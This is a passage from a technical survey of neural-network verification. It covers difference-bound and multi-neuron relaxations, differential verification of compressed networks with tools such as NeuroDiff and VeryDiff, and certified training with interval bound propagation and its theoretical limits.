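The corner points (−3, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 3) generate this whole set. To produce another point in the set, one chooses an amount for each corner, with at least one amount being zero, and subtracts it from both of that corner's coordinates. The new point takes the largest resulting value of each coordinate. For example, leaving (1, 1) unchanged, lowering (−1, 3) to (−2, 2) and lowering (−3, −1) by any amount gives (1, 2).

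The analyst can apply ReLU to the whole set by applying it to the three corners, which gives (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). These points generate exactly the original set's image under ReLU, without splitting into cases. In general, n neurons need only n + 1 points.

The affine layer causes the looseness, because difference bounds only approximate its outputs. In the example, the final set has 2.5 times the area of the true set. Splitting the input range and analysing each part separately reduces this ratio to 1.5, and splitting further reduces it to 1.25.

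The paper also derives how much a bound on the difference between an input and an output improves on intervals. If the weight connecting them is between 0 and 1, each end of the difference's range tightens by the weight times the width of the input's interval. For larger weights, each end tightens by that width. If the weight is negative, the difference bound gives no improvement, but the octagon's bound on the sum does.

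Without bounds on sums, the method can be quite loose. In a test network with 13 neurons, the true range of seven of the eight outputs is [0, 2]. The analysis found this range for three of them, but gave [0, 4] for another three and [0, 6] for the last. One of the loose outputs equals max(0, 2·x1), which difference bounds can't represent exactly.

The software, using only the generating points, analysed a network with 105 neurons in 0.75 seconds and two with 506 neurons in 89 and 105 seconds. In tests on random networks with one hidden layer, the time grew roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the full check took 35 seconds, including 6 seconds for the tropical analysis.

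Combining the relations from several layers is much slower, because it requires intersecting sets. Intersecting them is easy when they are described by inequalities, but converting between points and inequalities can take exponential time. A version that maintained both descriptions took 815 seconds for the 105-neuron network. It was also written in a slower programming language, so not all of the difference comes from the method.

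### Octagon constraints on a few chosen neurons

Few researchers seem to have adopted octatopes, and Bak and colleagues' 2024 article has only two citations in Scopus. Some recent work puts more general constraints on noise symbols. For example, *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) adds two linear constraints for each unstable ReLU neuron. But octagon-type constraints are still useful when they relate small groups of neurons.

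An example from *PRIMA* shows how. Two ReLU neurons have inputs z1 and z2, and their sums and differences satisfy ±z1 ± z2 ≤ 2, with z2 also at most 1.2. The first four constraints are equivalent to |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. Since ReLU(z) equals half of z + |z|, adding the two outputs gives

y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

Bounding each neuron separately gives looser bounds. The usual upper line for y1, whose input ranges over [−2, 2], is 0.5·z1 + 1, and the one for y2 is 0.375·z2 + 0.75. When z1 and z2 are both zero, these lines allow y1 + y2 to reach 1.75, while the joint bound allows only 1.

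The octahedral shape in *PRIMA* has 3^k − 1 constraints on the inputs of a group of k neurons. A pair has eight constraints, which form an octagon, and a group of three has 26.

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint bounds only where they expect a large benefit. Their method first runs DeepPoly, then selects two or three unstable neurons in one layer by estimating how splitting each neuron would affect the network's output bounds.

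The method measures the gap between each selected neuron's true output and one of its DeepPoly lines, then bounds sums and differences of these gaps. To tighten such a bound for two ReLU neurons, it computes the bound for each of the four combinations of signs and keeps the loosest. It then adds the results to a linear program that tightens the bounds throughout the network, and can repeat the process with other neurons.

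In the paper's example, a network's output must never be negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15, which is too low to prove this. Eight joint bounds on two neurons raise the lower bound to 0.1, which proves it. Bounding every group of neighbouring unstable neurons takes 12 joint bounds and gives the same result.

Shmuel and Katz tested the method in Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, on networks that classify MNIST digits. The table shows how many robustness queries each version solved with a limit of 235 minutes per query. In the network names, 5 × 100 means five layers of 100 neurons. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero, as ReLU does.

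| Network | Queries | DeepPoly alone | With joint bounds on chosen neurons | With joint bounds on nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
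| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The benefit of joint bounds depends strongly on the network. For the one with eight layers of 100 neurons, computing a few joint bounds nearly tripled the number of solved queries, but computing them for nearly all neurons used up the time limit. For the network with multiplication and softmax, the verifier solved seven more queries with the full set of joint bounds than with the selected ones.

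Even a small set of joint bounds takes time to compute. Marabou computed them only once, before splitting the problem, because recomputing them for every subproblem would have been too slow. DeepPoly alone was faster on many easy queries.

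## Comparing two networks or two inputs by bounding differences directly

Besides relating two neurons in one network on the same input, verifiers can bound the difference between a neuron and its counterpart in a second network, or between the values one neuron takes for two inputs. Engineers often shrink a trained network before installing it on a small device, by deleting weights (pruning) or rounding them (quantization). They then want proof that the smaller network gives nearly the same outputs as the original. They may also want proof that a single network gives similar outputs for any two similar inputs.

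### Why subtracting two ranges fails

Suppose a network and its compressed copy each have one output. Each output ranges over [0, 10], and for any given input the two never differ by more than 0.1. An analyst who computes the two ranges separately and then subtracts them gets

[0, 10] − [0, 10] = [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10].

This is 100 times as wide as the true range, [−0.1, 0.1], and two unrelated networks with the same output ranges would give the same result.

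Splitting the input set into smaller pieces helps, but slowly. To prove that two outputs differ by less than 1 by subtracting their bounds, the analyst needs pieces on which each output varies by less than 1. If the original network's output is the sum of five inputs that each range over [0, 2], that takes more than 100,000 boxes.

### NeuroDiff: a difference for every matched pair

*NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) computes the difference between two networks at every layer instead of only at the end. The networks must have the same layout, so that every neuron n in the original has a counterpart n′ in the copy. A pruned network meets this requirement because a deleted connection can be treated as a connection with weight zero.

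Let Δ = n′ − n. If a connection has weight w in the original and w′ in the copy, it contributes

w′·n′ − w·n = w′·Δ + (w′ − w)·n

to the difference in the next layer. The term w′·Δ passes on the existing difference, and (w′ − w)·n adds the effect of the changed weight.

In the paper's example, two inputs x1 and x2 range over [−2, 2]. One neuron in the original network has the input 1.9·x1 − 1.9·x2, and rounding the weights turns this into 2·x1 − 2·x2. The two expressions range over [−7.6, 7.6] and [−8, 8], but their difference is 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2, which stays within [−0.4, 0.4].

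ReLU never widens a gap between two numbers and never reverses their order, so ReLU(n′) − ReLU(n) always lies between 0 and Δ. If Δ ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, NeuroDiff uses the bounds

l·(u − Δ)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(n′) − ReLU(n) ≤ u·(Δ − l)/(u − l).

In the example, these bounds are 0.5·Δ − 0.2 and 0.5·Δ + 0.2. ReluDiff, an earlier tool from the same group, kept only the two numbers −0.4 and 0.4. The gap between the sloping bounds is half as wide, and they also record how the difference depends on the inputs. NeuroDiff has tighter versions for pairs in which one neuron is always on.

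NeuroDiff can also represent the difference after ReLU with a new symbol, much like a noise symbol, so that its error can partly cancel in later layers. Each new symbol removes references to earlier ones and increases the running time, so NeuroDiff limits how many it adds and gives priority to unstable neurons in early layers.

The example network has two hidden layers of two neurons each. The table gives the range each method finds for the difference between the two outputs.

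| Method | Output difference |
|---|---|
| Subtract separately computed bounds | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| NeuroDiff, sloping bounds only | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| NeuroDiff, with a new symbol | [−1.65, 1.18] |

For larger tests, Paulsen and Wang cut the weights of 49 networks from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the task was to prove within 30 minutes that this changed the scores by less than 0.01. NeuroDiff proved 138 of 143 cases, and an improved version of ReluDiff proved 91. The gap was wider on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. When 24 randomly chosen pixels in each image could take any value, NeuroDiff completed 99 of 100 proofs and the improved ReluDiff completed one.

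NeuroDiff's two techniques, sloping bounds and symbols, bound the output difference much more tightly together than separately. When every pixel of an MNIST image could change by up to 8 of 255 grey levels, the improved ReluDiff bounded the difference by 3.80 on average. Sloping bounds alone reduced this to 2.39, symbols alone to 3.77, and both together to 1.30. On some easy problems, the extra computation made NeuroDiff slightly slower than ReluDiff.

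### Differential zonotopes

Ordinary zonotopes reduce the error from analyzing two networks separately and subtracting the results, but they don't eliminate it. Both networks start from the same noise symbols, which can cancel in the subtraction, but each unstable ReLU neuron adds a new symbol in its own network. These new symbols are independent of each other, so they don't cancel even if the networks are identical.

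*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and Janzen, 2025; first released in October 2024) solves this with a third zonotope. Its tool, VeryDiff, propagates through the layers together one zonotope for each network and one for the difference between the networks. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. At an affine layer, VeryDiff updates the difference with NeuroDiff's formula, applied to whole matrices.

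At a ReLU layer, each neuron of a matched pair can be off, on or unstable, which gives nine cases. Let x and y be the inputs of the two neurons.

| Neuron in network 1 | Neuron in network 2 | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | x |
| off | on | −y |
| on | on | x − y, as before |
| unstable | off | network 1's approximated output |
| off | unstable | minus network 2's approximated output |
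| unstable | on | x − y + ReLU(−x), with a new symbol |
| on | unstable | x − y − ReLU(−y), with a new symbol |
| unstable | unstable | a strip around a multiple of x − y, with a new symbol |

Only the last three cases add an approximation to the difference itself. When both neurons are unstable, the strip's thickness depends on the range of x − y, not on the ranges of x and y. The strip is the same as the one between NeuroDiff's two bounds if x − y ranges over [−0.4, 0.4], and it has zero thickness if x − y is always zero.

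The rounded neuron from before shows how much this saves. The table gives the difference between its output and the original's.

| Method | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|
| Subtract two boxes | [−7.6, 8] |
| Subtract two DeepZ zonotopes | [−4, 4.2] |
| Differential zonotope | [−0.4, 0.4] |
| True range | [0, 0.4] |

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff mainly on pruned networks, some of them trained further after pruning. In most tests, the two networks' outputs had to stay within a fixed distance of each other. The last row of the next table covers networks that classify particles for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In those tests, both networks had to predict the same class whenever the original was confident enough. A speed-up of 10 means VeryDiff was ten times as fast. The medians cover only problems that both tools solved.

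| Networks | Other tool | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by other tool | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15.4 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 150 | 110 | 141.3 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43.1 |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 516.9 |
| MNIST | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |
| LHC | α,β-CROWN | 77 | 18 | 324.5 |

VeryDiff's totals are higher in the NeuroDiff rows because NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property. The speed-up of 516.9 may be exaggerated, since α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time there refining neuron bounds, but the proof counts are accurate. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on MNIST, 110 against VeryDiff's 62.

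*Revisiting Differential Verification* compares VeryDiff with and without the third zonotope, which tracks the difference between the two networks. It reports that adding this zonotope raised the number of proofs on the MNIST networks about fifteenfold. The benefit may shrink when the two networks' weights differ more, or when ReLU approximations build up over many layers.

### When tracking the difference doesn't help

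The third zonotope slowed VeryDiff without helping on one common property, which requires two classifiers to always predict the same class, regardless of the original network's confidence.

Suppose the original network scores "cat" above "dog" by a margin m, and the analyst has proved that compression changes this margin by at most 0.2. If m can be as small as zero, even this tight bound allows the compressed network a margin of −0.2, so it could classify the input as "dog". If m is at least 0.6, the compressed network's margin is at least 0.4 and the class stays the same. Teuber and colleagues argue that the obstacle comes from the property being verified, so a different abstract domain wouldn't remove it.

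They therefore require agreement only where the original network's confidence, meaning the softmax probability of its top class, is at least δ. The top score then exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9, so the copy's scores can differ somewhat without changing the class. On the LHC networks with δ = 0.99, the third zonotope made VeryDiff up to 677 times as fast. The guarantee does not cover inputs on which the original is less confident, and it relies on the original's confidence being trustworthy.

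### Two nearby inputs to one network

A proof about two inputs to the same network can use the same three zonotopes. The weights are equal, so every difference comes from the inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) considers all pairs of nearby inputs in a large region, whereas a robustness proof for a single image covers only inputs near that image.

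The two inputs must share some noise symbols, but not all of them. Suppose x and y each range over [0, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. If they use the same symbol throughout, the zonotopes contain only pairs with x = y, so a proof would miss the others. If they use separate symbols throughout, their difference appears to range over [−1, 1]. Athavale and colleagues instead write

x = 0.5 + 0.45·ε1 + 0.05·ε2, y = 0.5 + 0.45·ε1 + 0.05·ε3.

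The shared symbol ε1 moves both inputs across the interval, while ε2 and ε3 let them differ. Their difference, 0.05·ε2 − 0.05·ε3, ranges over exactly [−0.1, 0.1]. This form contains every permitted pair and no others.

Any useful classifier gives some pairs of nearby inputs different classes, because two inputs can lie just either side of a boundary between classes. The property therefore requires the classes to match only above a confidence threshold, which may apply to one input or both. The table shows the lowest threshold tested for which the tool, TwoSafe, finished a proof within two hours.

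| Network | ReLU neurons | Largest input difference | Threshold for one input | Threshold for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The previous method had handled at most 15 ReLU neurons in its published tests. But the permitted input differences are very small. The network that recognizes activities such as walking and standing has 561 inputs, each ranging over [−1, 1], so a difference of 0.001 is 0.05% of the range. At a distance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6 for both inputs, TwoSafe found an actual pair of inputs that violates the property.

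### Splitting on the sign of a difference

Branch and bound usually splits a problem on whether one neuron's input is positive or negative. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in one run of the network than in another. Relational verification here means comparing several runs of one network. The property to verify is that two inputs within a distance ε of each other give outputs within a distance δ of each other.

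The tool SABRE first runs an existing method, RaVeN, which computes a range for each neuron in both runs and a separate range for the difference Δ between each matched pair of neurons. When both neurons in a pair are unstable, RaVeN uses the same sloping bounds as NeuroDiff. If RaVeN's bounds don't prove the property, SABRE picks a matched pair and analyzes the cases Δ ≥ 0 and Δ ≤ 0 separately.

When the difference Δ before ReLU ranges over [−0.4, 0.4], the sloping bounds enclose an area of 0.32 in the plane of differences before and after ReLU. If Δ ≥ 0, the difference after ReLU must lie between 0 and Δ, which gives a triangle of area 0.08. The case Δ ≤ 0 gives a second triangle of the same area, so splitting on the sign of Δ halves the total area to 0.16.

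To choose a pair, SABRE uses the dual of a linear program to estimate how much each possible split would tighten the bounds on the output difference. It then solves a linear program for each part, with the neurons of both runs and their differences as variables.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems and compared it with two methods that split on single neurons. All three started from RaVeN, so the last two columns count only additional problems. MNIST-F is a fully connected network, MNIST-C is a convolutional one, and GTSRB is the traffic-sign data set.

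| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by the better single-neuron method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST-F | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST-C | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

SABRE solved 204 additional problems in total, but 498 of the 817 remained unsolved. Choosing the pairs at random added only 116, so the selection rule accounts for much of the gain.

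On CIFAR-10, which method did better depended on how far apart the two inputs could be. At a distance of 1/256, SABRE solved five additional problems and each single-neuron method solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved eight more and the others four each. Splitting the difference range removes little when the range is already narrow. The CIFAR-10 network also has many more unstable neurons than the other convolutional networks, and knowing the sign of Δ doesn't settle whether either neuron is on. SABRE can therefore fail to prove a true property even after splitting every pair.

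### What carries over to one layer

The ReLU rule holds for any two numbers, including the values of neighbouring neurons in one layer. If n2 − n1 lies in [−0.1, 0.1] before ReLU, it stays in that interval afterwards.

The affine rule is much less useful for comparing two neurons in the same layer. They receive the same inputs, so the term w′·Δ is zero and their whole difference comes from their weights. Unlike a neuron and its compressed copy, they usually don't have nearly equal weights. In the rounded example network, the first two neurons have pre-activations 2·x1 − 2·x2 and x1 + x2. Bounding their difference directly gives [−8, 8], which is a third narrower than the [−12, 12] obtained by subtracting their ranges. For the neuron and its rounded copy, the same method reduced [−15.6, 15.6] to [−0.4, 0.4].

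Small differences between neurons in the same layer can also grow in the next layer. Suppose two neurons a and b are always equal and range over [0, 10]. If the next layer computes a + b and a − b, those two neurons can differ by 20. But when comparing two copies of a network, small differences between matched neurons stay small in the next layer, as long as the weights are close and not too large.

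The recorded range of the difference between two neurons can be narrow even if their weights aren't similar. The neurons may stay close in all the driving images because of what the images have in common, even if the propagated range is wide. The recorded range still needs a monitor, unlike the difference bounds that NeuroDiff and VeryDiff compute.

When two networks are matched copies, each neuron in the original pairs with the neuron of the same number in the copy, and reordering both networks in the same way doesn't change the differences between paired neurons. Adjacent neurons in a dense layer have no such natural pairing. Two networks trained from different random starting weights may compute similar functions with their neurons in different orders, and pairing neurons by number would then give wide bounds on the differences.

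A single network has natural pairs in a few places. The scores of two classes form one, because their difference determines which class scores higher. Neurons in the same max-pooling block form others, because the sign of their difference determines which value the block passes on. An analyst can choose these pairs from the network's design, without searching the data for neurons whose values happen to vary together.

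## Networks trained so that boxes suffice, and the limits of doing so

The methods described so far look for a shape that fits a given network, but an engineer can also train the network to fit the shape. The patch-certified networks in Das and colleagues' tests are an example, because box analysis proved slightly more about them than zonotope analysis did. The usual training method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which includes the box calculation in the loss that training minimises.

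### Penalising the worst point in the box

Ordinary training runs each image through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low score. IBP training lets every pixel vary by up to ε, which puts a box around the image, and propagates this box through the network to get bounds on the class scores. It then computes the loss for the worst case within these bounds, using the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for every other class.

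Suppose the box gives the intervals [2, 5] for "cat", the correct class, and [1, 3] for "dog". If the image itself scores 3.5 for cat and 2 for dog, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(2 − 3.5)), or about 0.20. For the worst combination, 2 for cat and 3 for dog, the loss is ln(1 + e), or about 1.31. Changing the weights can reduce the larger loss by moving the scores apart or narrowing the intervals.

Narrower intervals don't always require a different function. These two formulas give the same output for every x:

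1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

Both formulas fall from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and are constant elsewhere. For x in [0, 2], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for the first formula and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. The two have the same ordinary loss, but the second has a lower box loss. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a similar pair of networks.

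To keep training stable, engineers start with a tiny ε and raise it gradually. They also start with the ordinary loss and shift towards the box loss, using the weighted sum

κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(box loss),

where κ falls from 1 towards 0. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that giving the ordinary loss more weight than earlier studies had done improved the results.

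### The price in ordinary accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the class. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos compared IBP with three methods that combine boxes with something else:

- CROWN-IBP uses boxes for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds for the output.
- SABR searches for a damaging change to the image, then propagates a smaller box around the changed image.
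- MTL-IBP averages the box loss with the loss on an image changed in this way.

The losses in SABR and MTL-IBP can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a verifier has to check the full box after training. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, for one of the best settings found for each method. A perturbation of 2/255 means each pixel can change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels.

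| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.52 / 94.00 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.94 / 93.25 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 98.75 / 93.55 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66 / 93.73 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

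For small changes to photographs, SABR and MTL-IBP improve both kinds of accuracy considerably. At 8/255, all four methods certify about 35% of the images, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on large perturbations has stalled. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings on the test images, as is common in this field. Their CIFAR-10 results were worse when they tuned on separate images.

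*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares certified networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images changed by an attack but use no bounds. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10, with certified accuracies for the first 500 test images.

| Network | Perturbation | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
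|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Certified | 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Certified | 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The adversarially trained networks withstand attacks slightly better than the certified ones, but a verifier can prove almost nothing about them. Certified training, which lowers accuracy by 23 percentage points at 8/255, therefore makes networks easier to verify but not more resistant to known attacks.

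De Palma recovered a little accuracy by also training the last hidden layer of each certified network to imitate that of an adversarially trained one. At 2/255, this raised average ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%.

Verifying the most accurate certified networks also takes more than boxes. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a network with published MTL-IBP settings for 2/255, and CROWN alone certified 50.09% of the images. The published figure is 63.24%, obtained with a verifier that uses branch and bound. For a network trained with IBP alone, CROWN certified 53.21%, and attacks showed that no verifier could certify more than 57.50%.

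Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the choice of best networks unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues argue that future training methods should aim for networks that take little computation to verify.

### Approximating any continuous function

Baader and colleagues proved in 2019 that there are accurate networks that can be analysed with boxes. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and choose any tolerance δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network on which interval arithmetic, applied to any box of inputs, gives an output interval that contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ], where [l, u] is the range of f on that box.

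The proof constructs the network by cutting f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, it adds up "bumps", small networks that output 1 on a block of grid points and drop to 0 just outside it. It then clips the sum with 1 − ReLU(1 − z), which never exceeds 1, so however loose the intervals inside a slice become, they can't add more than the height of that slice. For any input box, at most four slices are inexact, two at each end of the range, so each end is off by at most δ.

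So if a complete verifier can prove an accurate network robust, another network exists that is about as accurate, and interval arithmetic can prove that network about as robust. If training doesn't find such a network, either the architecture is too small or the optimiser has failed.

The construction is far too large to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and even a grid with two points per value has about 10^925 points. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a wider class of activation functions. It also shows that converting an arbitrary network into one that can be analysed with intervals is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

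### Three points that no network can fully prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit that arises with just three points on a line. The network's output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of equal radius around them do not overlap if the radius is below 1. No ReLU network, of any size or layout, allows interval arithmetic to prove the correct sign for all three points at every radius below 1.

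Their example network has the correct sign throughout these intervals, yet interval arithmetic gives the output [−1, 1] for the inputs [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. One function that behaves this way is f(x) = ||x| − 2| − 1, which two ReLU layers can compute:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), v = h1 + h2 − 2, f = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) − 1.

| Input | h1 | h2 | v | ReLU(v) | ReLU(−v) | Output interval | True range |
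|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, −1] | 0 | [1, 3] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−2, 0] | 0 | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [1, 3] | [1, 3] | 0 | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] |

For the middle input, the box lets h1 and h2 reach 1 together, as in the earlier two-neuron network. For the outer inputs, it likewise lets ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v) reach their maxima together. An input interval of radius r gives the output interval [1 − 2r, 1] when centred at 0 and [−1, 2r − 1] when centred at −2 or 2, so interval arithmetic proves all three signs for radii below 0.5.

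Another network can get much closer to 1. Let S_c(x) be a clipped step that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from c − 0.01 to c + 0.01, and let

g(x) = 2·S_(−1)(x) − 2·S_1(x) − 1.

Up to radius 0.99, the three intervals touch the steep parts of the steps only at their ends, so interval arithmetic gives exactly −1, 1 and −1. At radius 0.995 around 0, S_(−1) can be as low as 0.75 and S_1 as high as 0.25. Interval arithmetic combines these values into a lower bound of 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the proof fails even though the true minimum on this interval is 0.5.

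Steeper steps move this failure closer to radius 1 but can't remove it. Any network with the correct signs must output zero at both −1 and 1, because the sign changes there. In g, the two terms 2·S_(−1) and −2·S_1 are (1, 0) at x = −1 and (2, −1) at x = 1. Both pairs sum to 1, which gives an output of zero. A box around the two pairs also contains their midpoint, (1.5, −0.5), which has the same sum. The midpoint lies strictly inside the box, so the box for a slightly smaller input interval, here [−0.995, 0.995], still contains it.

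Mirman and colleagues extend this idea to every ReLU network by working through it one operation at a time. They prove that if two inputs on a line give the same output, interval arithmetic also produces that output for some interval strictly between them. For the three points, this output is zero, so the proof must fail at some radius below 1.

The argument relies on the activation function never decreasing. It does not apply to a network built from absolute values, since interval arithmetic can compute the range of |x| exactly. In preliminary experiments, however, Mirman and colleagues found such networks no easier to train or to prove robust.

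### Alternating points and one hidden layer

The clipped steps in g need two hidden layers. With only one, interval arithmetic is limited even at a fixed radius. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6, … and require outputs that alternate between −1 and 1. They prove that with ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, interval arithmetic cannot establish the correct sign within radius α of every point for any network with one hidden layer. This threshold is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

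A ReLU neuron that switches on as x increases stays on for all larger x, so reversing the output's direction requires another neuron whose slope outweighs the combined slope of those already on. In a zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, each reversal requires a neuron with slope 2 or −2.

After ten reversals, the slopes still add up to 1 or −1, but their absolute values add up to 21. Interval arithmetic uses the absolute values, so an input interval of radius 0.5 produces an output interval about 20 wide, although the true output varies by only 0.5. Neurons that switch on in the opposite direction only move some of the looseness to the other end of the line. A network with one hidden layer can still classify all the points robustly, but interval arithmetic can't prove that it does.

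### Why the theorems are compatible

The approximation theorem allows an error of δ, while the three-point theorem requires proofs arbitrarily close to the decision boundary. Near −1 and 1, the function's output approaches zero, so even a tiny error can change its sign. For any fixed radius below 1, a network exists for which interval arithmetic proves all three signs, but no single network works for every radius below 1. The limit for alternating points applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer, whereas the approximation theorem does not fix the depth.

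Mirman and colleagues use their theorems to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. But the three-point theorem is a weak explanation for the benchmark results, because a benchmark tests one fixed perturbation size and doesn't require proofs all the way to the boundary. Limited network size and imperfect training are likelier causes.

### Why looser bounds can train better

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that training with tighter bounds often works worse than training with boxes, even though boxes are loose. The paper compared five kinds of bounds, using the same kind for training and certifying. Its tightness score measures how many images each kind of bound can certify on one normally trained network as the perturbation grows, so a higher score means tighter bounds. The hBox bounds follow affine layers exactly but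 give each unstable neuron a plain interval.

| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | high |

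Boxes were best in five of the six combinations of data set and network. The exception was a fully connected network for clothing images, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and boxes certified 40.4%.

With a perfect optimiser, training with bounds that are always tighter could never do worse. Jovanović and colleagues therefore attribute the result to gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and works poorly when the bounds jump or depend on the weights in complicated ways.

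CROWN's lower bound can jump even in a network with a single adjustable weight w, such as one with output 1 + ReLU(x + w) and x in [−1, 1]. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and box analysis computes this exactly. CROWN uses either a flat lower line or one with slope 1, whichever encloses less area, and switches between them at w = 0. Its lower bound is 1 when w is just below zero and drops to about 0 when w is just above. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop, so a small step can make the loss much worse.

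Sensitivity measures how complicated the bounds become as functions of a small shift in the first layer's weights. Box bounds are piecewise linear in the size of the shift. DeepZ multiplies by the slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights, so its bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow with every layer. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree could reach 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

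In another experiment, Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval by 1.5 at both ends before each ReLU, which reduced the certified accuracy on MNIST to 77.3%. They then widened the intervals by amounts that varied between 0 and 1.5, with sudden jumps. These intervals were tighter, and with few jumps the accuracy was 79.6%. With very frequent jumps it fell to 11.3%, about what a network gets by always answering "1". Tighter intervals therefore help in training, but frequent jumps can outweigh the benefit.

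Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They smoothed out the jumps by averaging the loss over many small random changes to the weights. The table gives the certified accuracy of a small convolutional network for each training method, using the same complete verifier throughout.

| Data set and perturbation | Boxes | DeepPoly | Boxes, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
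|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
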